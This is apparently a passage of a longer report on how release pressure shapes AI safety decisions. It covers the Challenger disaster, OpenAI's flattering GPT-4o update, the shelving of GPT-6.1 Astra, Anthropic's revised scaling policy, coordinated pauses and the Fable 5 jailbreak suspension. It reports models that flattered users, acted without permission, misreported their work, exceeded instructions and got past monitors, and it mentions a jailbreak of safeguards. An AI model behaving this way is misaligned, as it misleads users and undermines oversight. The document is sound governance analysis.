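The developer in the invented case has a week until its release. If it learns from the logs by Wednesday where the missing file came from, the release date does no harm. If it doesn't, the date will lead it to release without knowing, unless somebody with enough authority postpones the release. Without a date, the investigation would continue.

The gains from a release are usually easier to measure than the doubts about it. A team may know that its new agent finishes 8% more tasks and that customers preferred it in a trial, while the case against it is one engineer's unease about one file. A manager can cite these figures to defend a release that turns out badly, but has nothing comparable to defend a cancellation.

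Companies also divide responsibility for a release among teams. The security team can truthfully report that the sandbox passed its tests, the training team that the model passed its tests, and the product team that customers are happy. But it may be nobody's job to explain the file, and each team may assume that another would have objected if the file mattered.

Staff may also grow more tolerant each time a warning proves harmless. This is partly reasonable, because past warnings are evidence about the next one, but the evidence is weaker than it feels. Even if one warning in seven were real, ten in a row would be harmless about a fifth of the time.

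### The Challenger launch of 1986

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this growing tolerance the "normalisation of deviance", an idea she developed by studying the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-ring seals in its booster rockets had failed and let hot gas escape. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that the booster manufacturer's engineers had advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F.

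A presidential commission concluded that managers had knowingly taken a chance on the Challenger launch to keep to the schedule. Vaughan began with the same view but gave it up, explaining in *Theorizing disaster* (2004) that she had found "mistake, not misconduct". The shuttle's seals had been damaged on earlier flights. Each time, engineers first treated the damage as a sign of danger, then analysed it and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. When the next shuttle came back safely, the decision became a precedent for accepting the same damage again, and later for accepting more. Managers and engineers made these decisions together, including the engineers who later opposed the launch.

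In Vaughan's account, much of the effect of pressure came years before that launch, when budget cuts and a faster flight schedule made compromises between cost, schedule and safety seem normal to everyone. One manager told her that he had spent far more time on the boosters' parachutes than on the seals, because a failed parachute meant losing an expensive booster at sea, whereas a worn seal had no serious economic consequences. NASA's review process made things worse. Engineers argued over thick packages of charts for a day at the lowest level, but by the top level the material had been cut to two pages and the discussion to ten minutes.

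The main lesson for AI is that pressure can exist without open conflict. An investigator who looks only for managers overruling engineers could miss it at a company where everyone has come to accept the same compromise.

The comparison is also weak because nobody outside the AI companies has evidence like Vaughan's. She could read more than 122,000 pages of NASA's documents, along with transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. Without similar records, outsiders can't show that AI companies' staff reclassified the same warning again and again. OpenAI's on-call staff decided on 27 June 2026 to let a hacking test continue, which looks like normalised deviance, but one decision isn't enough to establish a pattern.

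The technology also differs. NASA couldn't check the seals during a flight or call a shuttle back after launch. A developer can watch a chatbot in use and withdraw it within a day or so, so it is more reasonable to tolerate small faults. That reasoning applies much less to an agent that can do serious damage before anyone reacts. On the other hand, every shuttle flew with seals of much the same kind, so each flight gave engineers some information about the next. A new AI model can behave quite differently from the last one, so a record of harmless surprises is an even poorer guide than it was at NASA.

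### OpenAI's flattering update

Companies rarely describe how they overrode an internal doubt, but OpenAI did so for the April 2025 GPT-4o update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is the technical term for telling users what they want to hear.

OpenAI normally tests many small changes to a model separately, then combines them and tests the result. This update included changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, and more recent data. OpenAI added a reward signal to the reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

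Automated tests of the combined model's skills and behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". They didn't identify flattery as a problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

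OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, giving most weight to trial users' reactions, and later called this "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users soon shared examples of the flattery, and by Sunday their complaints and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the fault clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began returning ChatGPT to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults.

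A few days later OpenAI announced new release rules. Staff would formally consider deception, unreliability, made-up facts, a bad personality and similar faults as reasons to block a release. They could block one based on testers' impressions, even when an A/B test looked good. OpenAI also promised to test for flattery and announce even subtle updates, and said it might add a trial with volunteers. In its earlier, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had promised to give users' long-term satisfaction much more weight.

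### Commercial pressure or poor measurement

OpenAI doesn't mention a deadline, a rival or a sales target in its account. This is weak evidence that none of them influenced the release, because a company explaining an embarrassing mistake has little reason to bring them up. But OpenAI also didn't announce the update in advance, because it expected the changes to be subtle, so customers weren't waiting for a particular date. It could probably have spent another week on the update without losing much.

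The evidence of poor measurement is much stronger. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time and researchers at the company were studying users' emotional reliance on chatbots. The user trial was also not fully independent of the model's training. It relied partly on counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn more thumbs-up. The model should therefore do well on that count whether or not its answers had improved. The trial gave OpenAI little reason to dismiss its testers' doubts.

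Commercial pressure may still have influenced what OpenAI chose to measure. A company that sells a chatbot has more reason to track how much people like and use it than whether it agrees with them too readily. The NASA manager paid attention to the parachutes for a similar reason. This influence on measurement seems to me the most plausible way that pressure affected the update, but nothing in OpenAI's account proves it, and a charity running a free chatbot might also have asked people whether they liked the answers.

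As with the alert of 27 June, the warning may look stronger in hindsight than it was, because OpenAI hasn't said how often testers felt that an update was slightly off when it turned out to be fine. Still, a short delay would have done little harm. If a bad release did 20 times as much harm as a week's delay, a 5% chance that the testers were right would have justified waiting.

OpenAI also framed the question in a way that favoured release. It asked whether the testers' impressions were enough to hold back the update, so the doubters had to prove their case. Similarly, the chief engineer of NASA's booster project told Vaughan that anyone who wanted a redesign had to show that the existing design was unsafe to fly. OpenAI could instead have asked its testers what felt wrong and written a quick test for it. Without such a test, extra time would probably have produced more favourable results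 and the same decision.

### Less time to test

For other dangers, time matters a great deal. The complaint that OpenAI rushes its safety work dates to at least May 2024, when Jan Leike, who co-led its team on controlling future AI systems, resigned. Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had fit its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to examine o3, a model designed to reason at length, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said that automated tests and other improvements had made its evaluations more efficient.

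That answer is reasonable for tests that a computer can run and score, but less convincing for dangers that people find by experimenting with a model. According to the Financial Times, one person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Both reports show that some people doing the work thought they had too little time, which is a reason to give less weight to a clean result, though neither shows that a longer test would have found something serious in GPT-4o or o3.

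By 2026 OpenAI was releasing models much more often than before. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, Gangwar (2026) describes the company's pace in September as "breakneck". OpenAI released six models in less than 11 weeks: GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, and GPT-6.2 versions of Astra and Sol on 17 November.

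Release dates are only a rough guide to testing time, because a company can test several models at once. GPT-6 Astra had at least 27 days, since OpenAI announced worrying results on 7 August and didn't start releasing the model until 3 September. The company was also strengthening its security then, so the wait may be a poor guide to how long it spends on a model without worrying results.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, thought the pace was still too fast. He resigned in early October 2026, and Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his complaint that the company "sprints from one launch to the next". OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

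Robinson's argument was mainly about culture. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that he criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, finding its problems, then improving the safeguards. He thinks this makes occasional failures inevitable, and that they are growing as models become more capable. NASA followed a similar pattern with its repeated repairs to the shuttle's seals, which seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning.

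In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, the blogger thezvi quotes several reactions to the essay. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon defended iterative deployment as a "massive success". He argued that if AI is now too dangerous to develop much further this way, people learned that because companies had released their models. Miles Brundage, who regrets helping to popularise the idea, accepts that companies can learn some things only from real use. But he objects to releasing a model with flaws the company already knows about when this teaches it nothing and only gets the product out sooner.

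Brundage's distinction helps separate a reasonable trial from haste. The GPT-4o update falls between the two. OpenAI knew that something felt wrong but not what it was. Real use revealed the problem, although a few more conversations with the testers might have revealed it too.

Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 major releases, so he has seen far more of these decisions than any outsider. But his essay describes a general pattern and can't show that any one release would have gone differently at a slower pace.

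### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that developers don't always give in to pressure to release. The company had planned to launch the model in October 2026 and add it to ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, it said it had shelved the release.

Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. OpenAI didn't name the evaluations. The article calls OpenAI's decision to shelve the model a rare case of a major developer holding one back on safety grounds. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model acted without permission, misreported what it had done, and used outside tools when this was unsafe.

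The fault seems to have been closely tied to the improvement OpenAI wanted. The new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. This makes a model more useful to customers, but it may also continue when it should have stopped to ask. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, saying "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment. Jain said the model hadn't quite met the company's standard for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done.

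OpenAI had promised in 2025 to treat this kind of fault as a reason to block a release. The promise also covered made-up facts, but the company released the October 2026 ChatGPT update even though it made more factual errors than the old version. OpenAI had promised to consider such faults, not to reject every model that has them, so it may have decided that shorter and less flattering answers were worth the extra errors.

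The doubts about GPT-6.1 Astra, unlike those about GPT-4o, also had figures to support them. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in products, did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. OpenAI had advertised GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model, so releasing a less obedient successor a month later would have been awkward. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra therefore suggests that a measured fault can stop a release, but it is little evidence of what OpenAI would do if doubts again rested on a vague impression.

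Even a measured result can mislead. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks. OpenAI's test put the two models in the opposite order. Both findings could be correct, since the tests differed. But if a company lets its measurements overrule its staff's doubts, its decision may depend heavily on which test it happened to build.

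OpenAI also gave up less by shelving the model than it might seem. It had started selling GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, and released GPT-6.1 Sol the day after announcing the shelving. The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) gives 17 November as the release date of GPT-6.2 Astra. If that model replaced the shelved one, customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned.

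InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was OpenAI's first public model rated High for self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI development. The company extended its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. The rating measures what a model can do, so it doesn't show whether Astra follows instructions better than the model OpenAI held back.

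### Meta's delay

On 15 September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote on X that his company had delayed releasing Muse "for several months to focus on safety and security". ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) says that Meta used the time for more safety tests and security reviews. The article calls Muse an AI model, while Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) describes it as a personal AI agent.

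Meta's delay of several months was longer than any pause that OpenAI or Anthropic reported that year. If safety was the main reason, Meta accepted a considerable loss while its rivals kept releasing products. But Zuckerberg didn't describe a warning sign, a failed test or a planned launch date. Products are often late for several reasons at once, and caution is the most flattering one to give. Zuckerberg also had a reason to present the delay as a choice about safety, because he mentioned it while arguing that each company can set its own safe pace, a few days after the head of Anthropic had called for the whole industry to slow down.

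The delay is therefore weaker evidence than the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, where OpenAI named the faults and the launch it had given up.

### Pressure towards halting

Pressure can also push a company towards caution. In the post that ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces, Zuckerberg argued that people won't want agents that don't do what they ask, and that companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm.

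The argument about liability is sound in principle. In the example at the start of this section, outsiders bore 150 of the 200 units of harm. If they could recover their full losses in court, the company would have to count those losses, and its threshold for delaying would fall from 20% to 5%, the threshold that counts everyone's losses. In practice, though, victims may not learn which company's agent harmed them, and some harms are too large for any company to pay for.

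The argument about customers is less reliable, because customers don't always reject a model that serves them badly. GPT-4o's trial users liked the flattering version, and many people later campaigned to keep GPT-4o. Customers are more likely to reject an agent that deletes their files, but they have less reason to care if an agent breaks into somebody else's computers while doing its job for them.

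OpenAI was under heavy pressure to appear careful when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It had just paused training after another escape, its chief executive had publicly agreed that the industry should slow down, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors may want a company to keep releasing products, but they also dislike scandals. AI Central's *Profitable Panic* lists a US Federal Trade Commission investigation, a subpoena from California's attorney general and a new Senate bill on AI agents from around the same time. The safety results alone may have been enough to stop the release, but outsiders can't tell, because the announcement would have been the same whether the results or the pressure led to it.

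This outside pressure has limits. AI Central, which says the press exaggerates such incidents, points out that OpenAI's commercial products kept running while the company paused training. It also quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, as saying the company wouldn't "take ourselves far off the frontier". This suggests that OpenAI will accept short delays but won't give up its position, which is a problem if a danger takes more than a few weeks to fix.

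Pressure to halt can distort decisions too. A company that fears bad press more than harm may withdraw a chatbot over one offensive reply, because anyone can share a screenshot of it, and overlook an agent that quietly probes a server. Such a company may also discourage staff from writing down their doubts. After the Challenger accident, investigators interpreted a memo's warning of "catastrophe" as a desperate plea, but Vaughan found that the word was a standard NASA category that also applied to more than 700 other shuttle parts. Engineers who know that a lawyer may later read their memos this way might choose milder words or say nothing, which would leave the people deciding on a release with less information.

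### Decisions that stay private

The public hears about a disputed release mainly when it goes wrong, as with GPT-4o, and about a delay mainly when the company announces it or somebody leaks it. Outsiders usually never learn about a doubt that a company ignored without consequence, and they may not learn that it delayed an unannounced launch by three weeks to fix a fault. Counting the known cases would therefore give a misleading idea of how often companies give in to pressure, and it isn't clear whether the count would be too high or too low.

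Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had got past monitors and safeguards. Most of the results were not public, and the report's sources knew of no tangible harm. In the weeks before, OpenAI had published details of six cases of unexpected or worrying behaviour. Readers cannot tell from either figure how many incidents came up while a release was waiting, or what staff then decided.

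The known cases can still disprove the simplest claims on each side. OpenAI released a model despite its own testers' doubts, even though it had little to lose by waiting, so good intentions and several layers of testing aren't enough. But commercial pressure doesn't always prevail, since OpenAI also gave up a planned launch of its most advanced model.

A developer could check its own decisions for this distortion by logging every doubt that staff raise about a model, the number of days left until the planned release, what the company decided, and whether the doubt later proved justified. Suppose the company dismissed 60% of doubts in ordinary months and 85% in the last week before a release. The doubts raised in that week might be less serious, because earlier tests had caught the worst faults. But if the doubts dismissed in that week proved justified more often than those dismissed in ordinary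 months, the approaching release would be the likely reason for the higher dismissal rate.

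## Whether limits set in advance or by outsiders hold

If a company doubts it will judge well in the last week before a release, it can write down months ahead which results would stop the release, or give someone outside the company the power to stop it. Both remedies faced a serious test in 2026.

### Deciding beforehand

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky describes a developer's promise that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay releasing or developing the model until they are. He helped develop the idea with METR in 2023. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

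His main example is about chemical and biological weapons. The promise is triggered when a model can advise a would-be attacker well enough to give them a substantial chance of success, say more than 10%. He calls this capability a tripwire. The attacker he imagines has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A developer whose model could do this might release it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and might store it only where terrorists were very unlikely to steal it. If the developer couldn't manage either, it shouldn't even keep the model.

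Nobody can test for that tripwire directly, because volunteers would have to build weapons. Developers mostly use easier tasks, such as questions about biology, which a model would have to handle well long before it could replace an expert. A poor score suggests that the model is far from the tripwire, but a good score doesn't show that the model has reached it. Karnofsky therefore suggests making the safeguards compulsory when a model gets close to the tripwire. Anthropic took this approach with its precautions for Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

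People who expect the danger soon and people who doubt it will ever come can agree to the same promise, since the doubters expect never to have to act on it. A company can also prepare to keep the promise, for instance by hiring security staff a year before it needs them.

The promise should also help against pressure. A manager who wants to release a model can give a bad result slightly less weight, and nobody may notice. If the developer has published a rule, the manager has to break it or argue openly for changing it. Rules also make it fairer to judge people afterwards. With a rule on which alerts should stop a hacking test, outsiders could ask whether OpenAI's on-call staff had followed it on 27 June 2026, instead of judging them by what happened later.

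### Rules written in ignorance

The main objection is that people set thresholds before they know what the systems will be like. Karnofsky accepts much of this. He expects some of the tests and safeguards of 2024 to look ill-conceived within a year or two, and he thinks the most important risks may be some nobody has considered. He also thinks such promises suit a few large disasters better than harm that builds up through many small incidents. ChatGPT's flattery in 2025 did harm of the second kind.

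The events of 2026 partly confirm these doubts. A capability threshold slowed the development of Astra in August, but a developer that watched only such thresholds could easily have missed the conduct that led to the Hugging Face breach and to the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra.

A threshold can also be triggered for the wrong reason. The essay *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a commitment a careful person might have written in 2020, to pause AI development if a model shows what looks like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, or pretends to be aligned. It argues that models have now done these things, or nearly, and that nobody knows what safeguards would be adequate, so companies should pause.

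That argument is right that people get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them. But the imagined rule, taken literally, would have stopped the whole field because Facebook's bargaining bots had already learned to deceive in 2017. It is hard to write a rule years ahead that covers a model deceiving its supervisors but not a bot bluffing in a game.

Developers therefore need to be able to revise their thresholds, but outsiders may not be able to tell whether a company has learned something or is giving in to the pressure that the threshold was supposed to resist. The company has probably learned something if it makes the change well before any of its models comes near the threshold, but it may be giving in if a model is already close.

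### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, pairing levels of capability with the safeguards each would require, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. An update in October 2024 made the assessments more flexible but, according to *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

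Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the promise with a roadmap of planned safety work, regular reports on risk and some review by outsiders. It has an appendix on competitors, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over them. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic board member contrasted the new flexibility with being tied to the mast. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses knows that he will want to steer towards the Sirens when he hears them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast with a rope that he cannot untie himself.

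Anthropic gave two main reasons. The first was that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (the policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Firstpost quotes the second, a complaint that governments had come to care more about competitiveness and growth, and that discussion of safety had made little headway at the US federal level.

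Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, supported the change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that he had hoped governments would treat company policies as a minimum for regulation. He added that bringing about a substantial pause without regulation had not been one of the core goals, although many people assumed it was.

The critics mostly worried about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that the company had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. thezvi also quotes Yudkowsky, who said he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* pointed out that Karnofsky, in his 2024 paper, wrote of delaying "if needed" and didn't add that the promise lapses when other companies carry on. But Karnofsky also suggested in the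 paper that early promises could contain an escape clause, which would let a developer stop complying if a rival that had made no such promise was close to building a more capable model.

The competition argument is serious, but it was not new in 2026. Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise, and Karnofsky described the problem in 2024. Anthropic's models had since become far more capable, which made the promise more likely to require an expensive pause. Anthropic did keep the less expensive part of the policy, adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4 when it couldn't rule out a danger. But it withdrew the promise to pause before the public could see whether it would keep it.

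Anthropic still paused some of its training work in the spring and summer of 2026, so a company evidently doesn't need a binding promise to pause for a few weeks. A promise matters more for a long pause that would let rivals overtake, and for outsiders who want to know beforehand what a company will do. Outsiders now have less basis for predicting that. Anthropic had published three further versions of the policy by 26 May, making four in about three months, and a policy that changes so often can guide staff but can't bind the company.

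### What the policies commit companies to

Anthropic's policy had been among the firmer ones. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the organisation SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and backed each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons.

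Under their standard for halting, a company should say how much risk it will accept, in terms of how likely and how severe the harm is. It should then choose a measurable sign that the risk has risen and a measurable level of protection to match. If it can't reach that level, it should commit to pausing development or deployment until it can.

Anthropic had the highest overall score against the standard, 34%, Cohere had the lowest, 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. For big steps such as pausing development, most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and often left unclear who had the final say. METR's comparison of the same kind of document had found that conditions for halting deployment were common, but Stelling and colleagues' results suggest that many of these conditions leave the company free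 to decide when the time comes.

Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody had yet identified, such as the one behind the Hugging Face breach.

These scores measure documents, not conduct. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. They also based their criteria on a framework that one of them, Siméon Campos, had helped write, so a company with a sensible but different approach could do badly. Still, low scores were avoidable, since a company that copied the best practice found anywhere among the twelve would have scored 54%, three times the median.

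### Rivals that carry on

How far competition justifies carrying on depends on how dangerous the rival's system is and how much a pause would improve the rival's chance of finishing first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies are racing to build a powerful system and only the first one built can cause a disaster. The more careful company's system has a 4% chance of causing one if the company carries on, and a 1% chance if it pauses for better safeguards. The rival's system has a 6% chance, and the rival has a 20% chance of finishing first if the careful company doesn't pause.

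If the careful company carries on, the total risk is (0.8 × 4%) + (0.2 × 6%) = 4.4%. If it pauses, and the rival's chance of finishing first becomes x, the total is (1 − x) × 1% + x × 6%. The two totals are equal when x is 68%, so pausing is safer unless it raises the rival's chance of finishing first from 20% to more than 68%. A two-week pause is very unlikely to do that, but a pause with no end date might.

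The result changes if the rival is less careless. If the rival's system had a 4% chance of causing a disaster, the same as the careful company's without a pause, pausing could not increase the total risk, however far the company fell behind. The competition argument therefore works only if the rival's system would be more dangerous than the company's own would be without a pause. Companies can easily believe this about one another, but they can't all be right.

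The example leaves out some reasons to carry on. A company that falls behind may lose influence over regulation, as well as the money and the access to advanced models that its safety research depends on. The example also leaves out the possibility that rivals would slow down if the leader did.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires for a High or Critical capability if another developer releases a model with that capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

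This clause is reasonable because a company prevents less harm by guarding an ability that anyone can already get elsewhere. It is also easier to check than a judgement about which company is ahead, since it depends on something a rival has released. But if several companies adopted such clauses, each could end up with safeguards only slightly stricter than those of the least careful company, even though no single change would add much risk. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry in this way.

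OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, so the clause may be changed or removed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate policy for meeting its legal duties, says that the company will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level unless it adds measures that reduce the risk enough. That rule does not mention rivals. However, OpenAI decides what level is acceptable, and it still uses the Preparedness Framework as well.

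### Pausing together

If several developers stop at once, none of them loses ground to the others. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme for this. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses some work and tells the other developers, who pause related work too. They then study the capability, add precautions, and restart only when they have met agreed safety thresholds.

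Alaga and Schuett describe four ways a pause could come about. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, hire the same auditor to coordinate their pauses, or pause because the law requires it. An agreement among competitors to stop work might break competition law, which is one reason to involve a government.

A joint pause also increases the losses from a false alarm. If the threshold for one company to halt is 2% and five companies halt on the same alert, the losses are five times as large, and the threshold rises to 10% unless the other four halts also avert some harm. Those halts may well avert harm if the companies build similar models in similar ways, but a fault in one company's sandbox gives the others little reason to stop. A developer might also test less thoroughly, or keep quiet about a bad result, if reporting it would halt the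 whole industry.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed itself on its own to the first proposal, the only one of the three that didn't require anybody to slow down, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. The essay is consistent with Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise, since both follow from the belief that a company achieves little by slowing down alone.

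Mark Zuckerberg objected that each company can set its own safe pace. His argument relies on pressure from customers and courts, which is weakest when an agent harms outsiders.

Donald Trump, the US president, also rejected guardrails for AI that month, saying the only one it needed was a strong and smart president. He later promised never to "stifle" the technology. Without government support, a coordinated pause would depend on companies that may be unable to agree to one lawfully and have no way to enforce it. Trump's remark implies that the president should decide case by case when to stop an AI system, which his administration had already tried in June.

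### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against use for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive security work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand, according to a source close to the company, and that the government hadn't objected.

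Two days later, on Thursday evening, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak that got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted the administration. Officials spent much of Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 pm and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details.

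Anthropic did not comply. At 5:21 pm it received an export control order forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody that night.

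The White House and Anthropic disagree about the hours before the order. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Nolan (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said officials asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the administration then reluctantly issued the order. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that other companies' models could do the same things without one.

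Officials may have had another reason for the order. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that they were worried about access to Mythos from China. It was unclear how they had learned of this or who had gained access, and Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised the matter with it.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, over 100 of them according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

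Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company trained a new classifier in the meantime. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to some future models, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. But Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) says it remained unclear which changes had met the government's concerns, especially about foreign users.

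### Whether it was a false alarm

Amazon's researchers had found a gap in the safeguards, so the warning had some basis. The government's decision depended on whether the gap let people do serious harm they couldn't have done otherwise.

On the public evidence, it probably didn't. According to Anthropic, the technique led Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model the company tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day.

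Anthropic had also designed the safeguards with a margin. Its classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. As a result, someone can get past a classifier without obtaining anything dangerous. Anthropic distinguishes such minor cases from a universal jailbreak, which opens up a whole class of harmful abilities. Nobody had reported a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the time it returned.

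Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic or people it consulted. The company ran the comparison with other models and gave Moussouris the report. Anthropic also says that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both its old and new safeguards extremely strong. The government hasn't published its evidence. If a hostile group really was using the jailbreak to do more than Amazon had, the warning was better justified than it looks.

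Even then, the order didn't fit the danger well. A jailbreak works equally well for citizens and foreigners, so if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, a ban on foreign users would still have let citizens use it. The order also stopped security staff from using Mythos 5, although they had permission to use the abilities that a jailbreak of Fable 5 might expose. The government seems to have wanted a temporary halt while Anthropic repaired the safeguards, and export controls were a clumsy way to get one.

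Officials had a reasonable argument for that halt. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few people could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic could restart it at any time. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. According to the argument for halting early, a pause of a day or two while both sides examined Amazon's report would have been a small loss. But the government gave Anthropic no written evidence to examine and set no condition for restarting, and the halt lasted 18 days.

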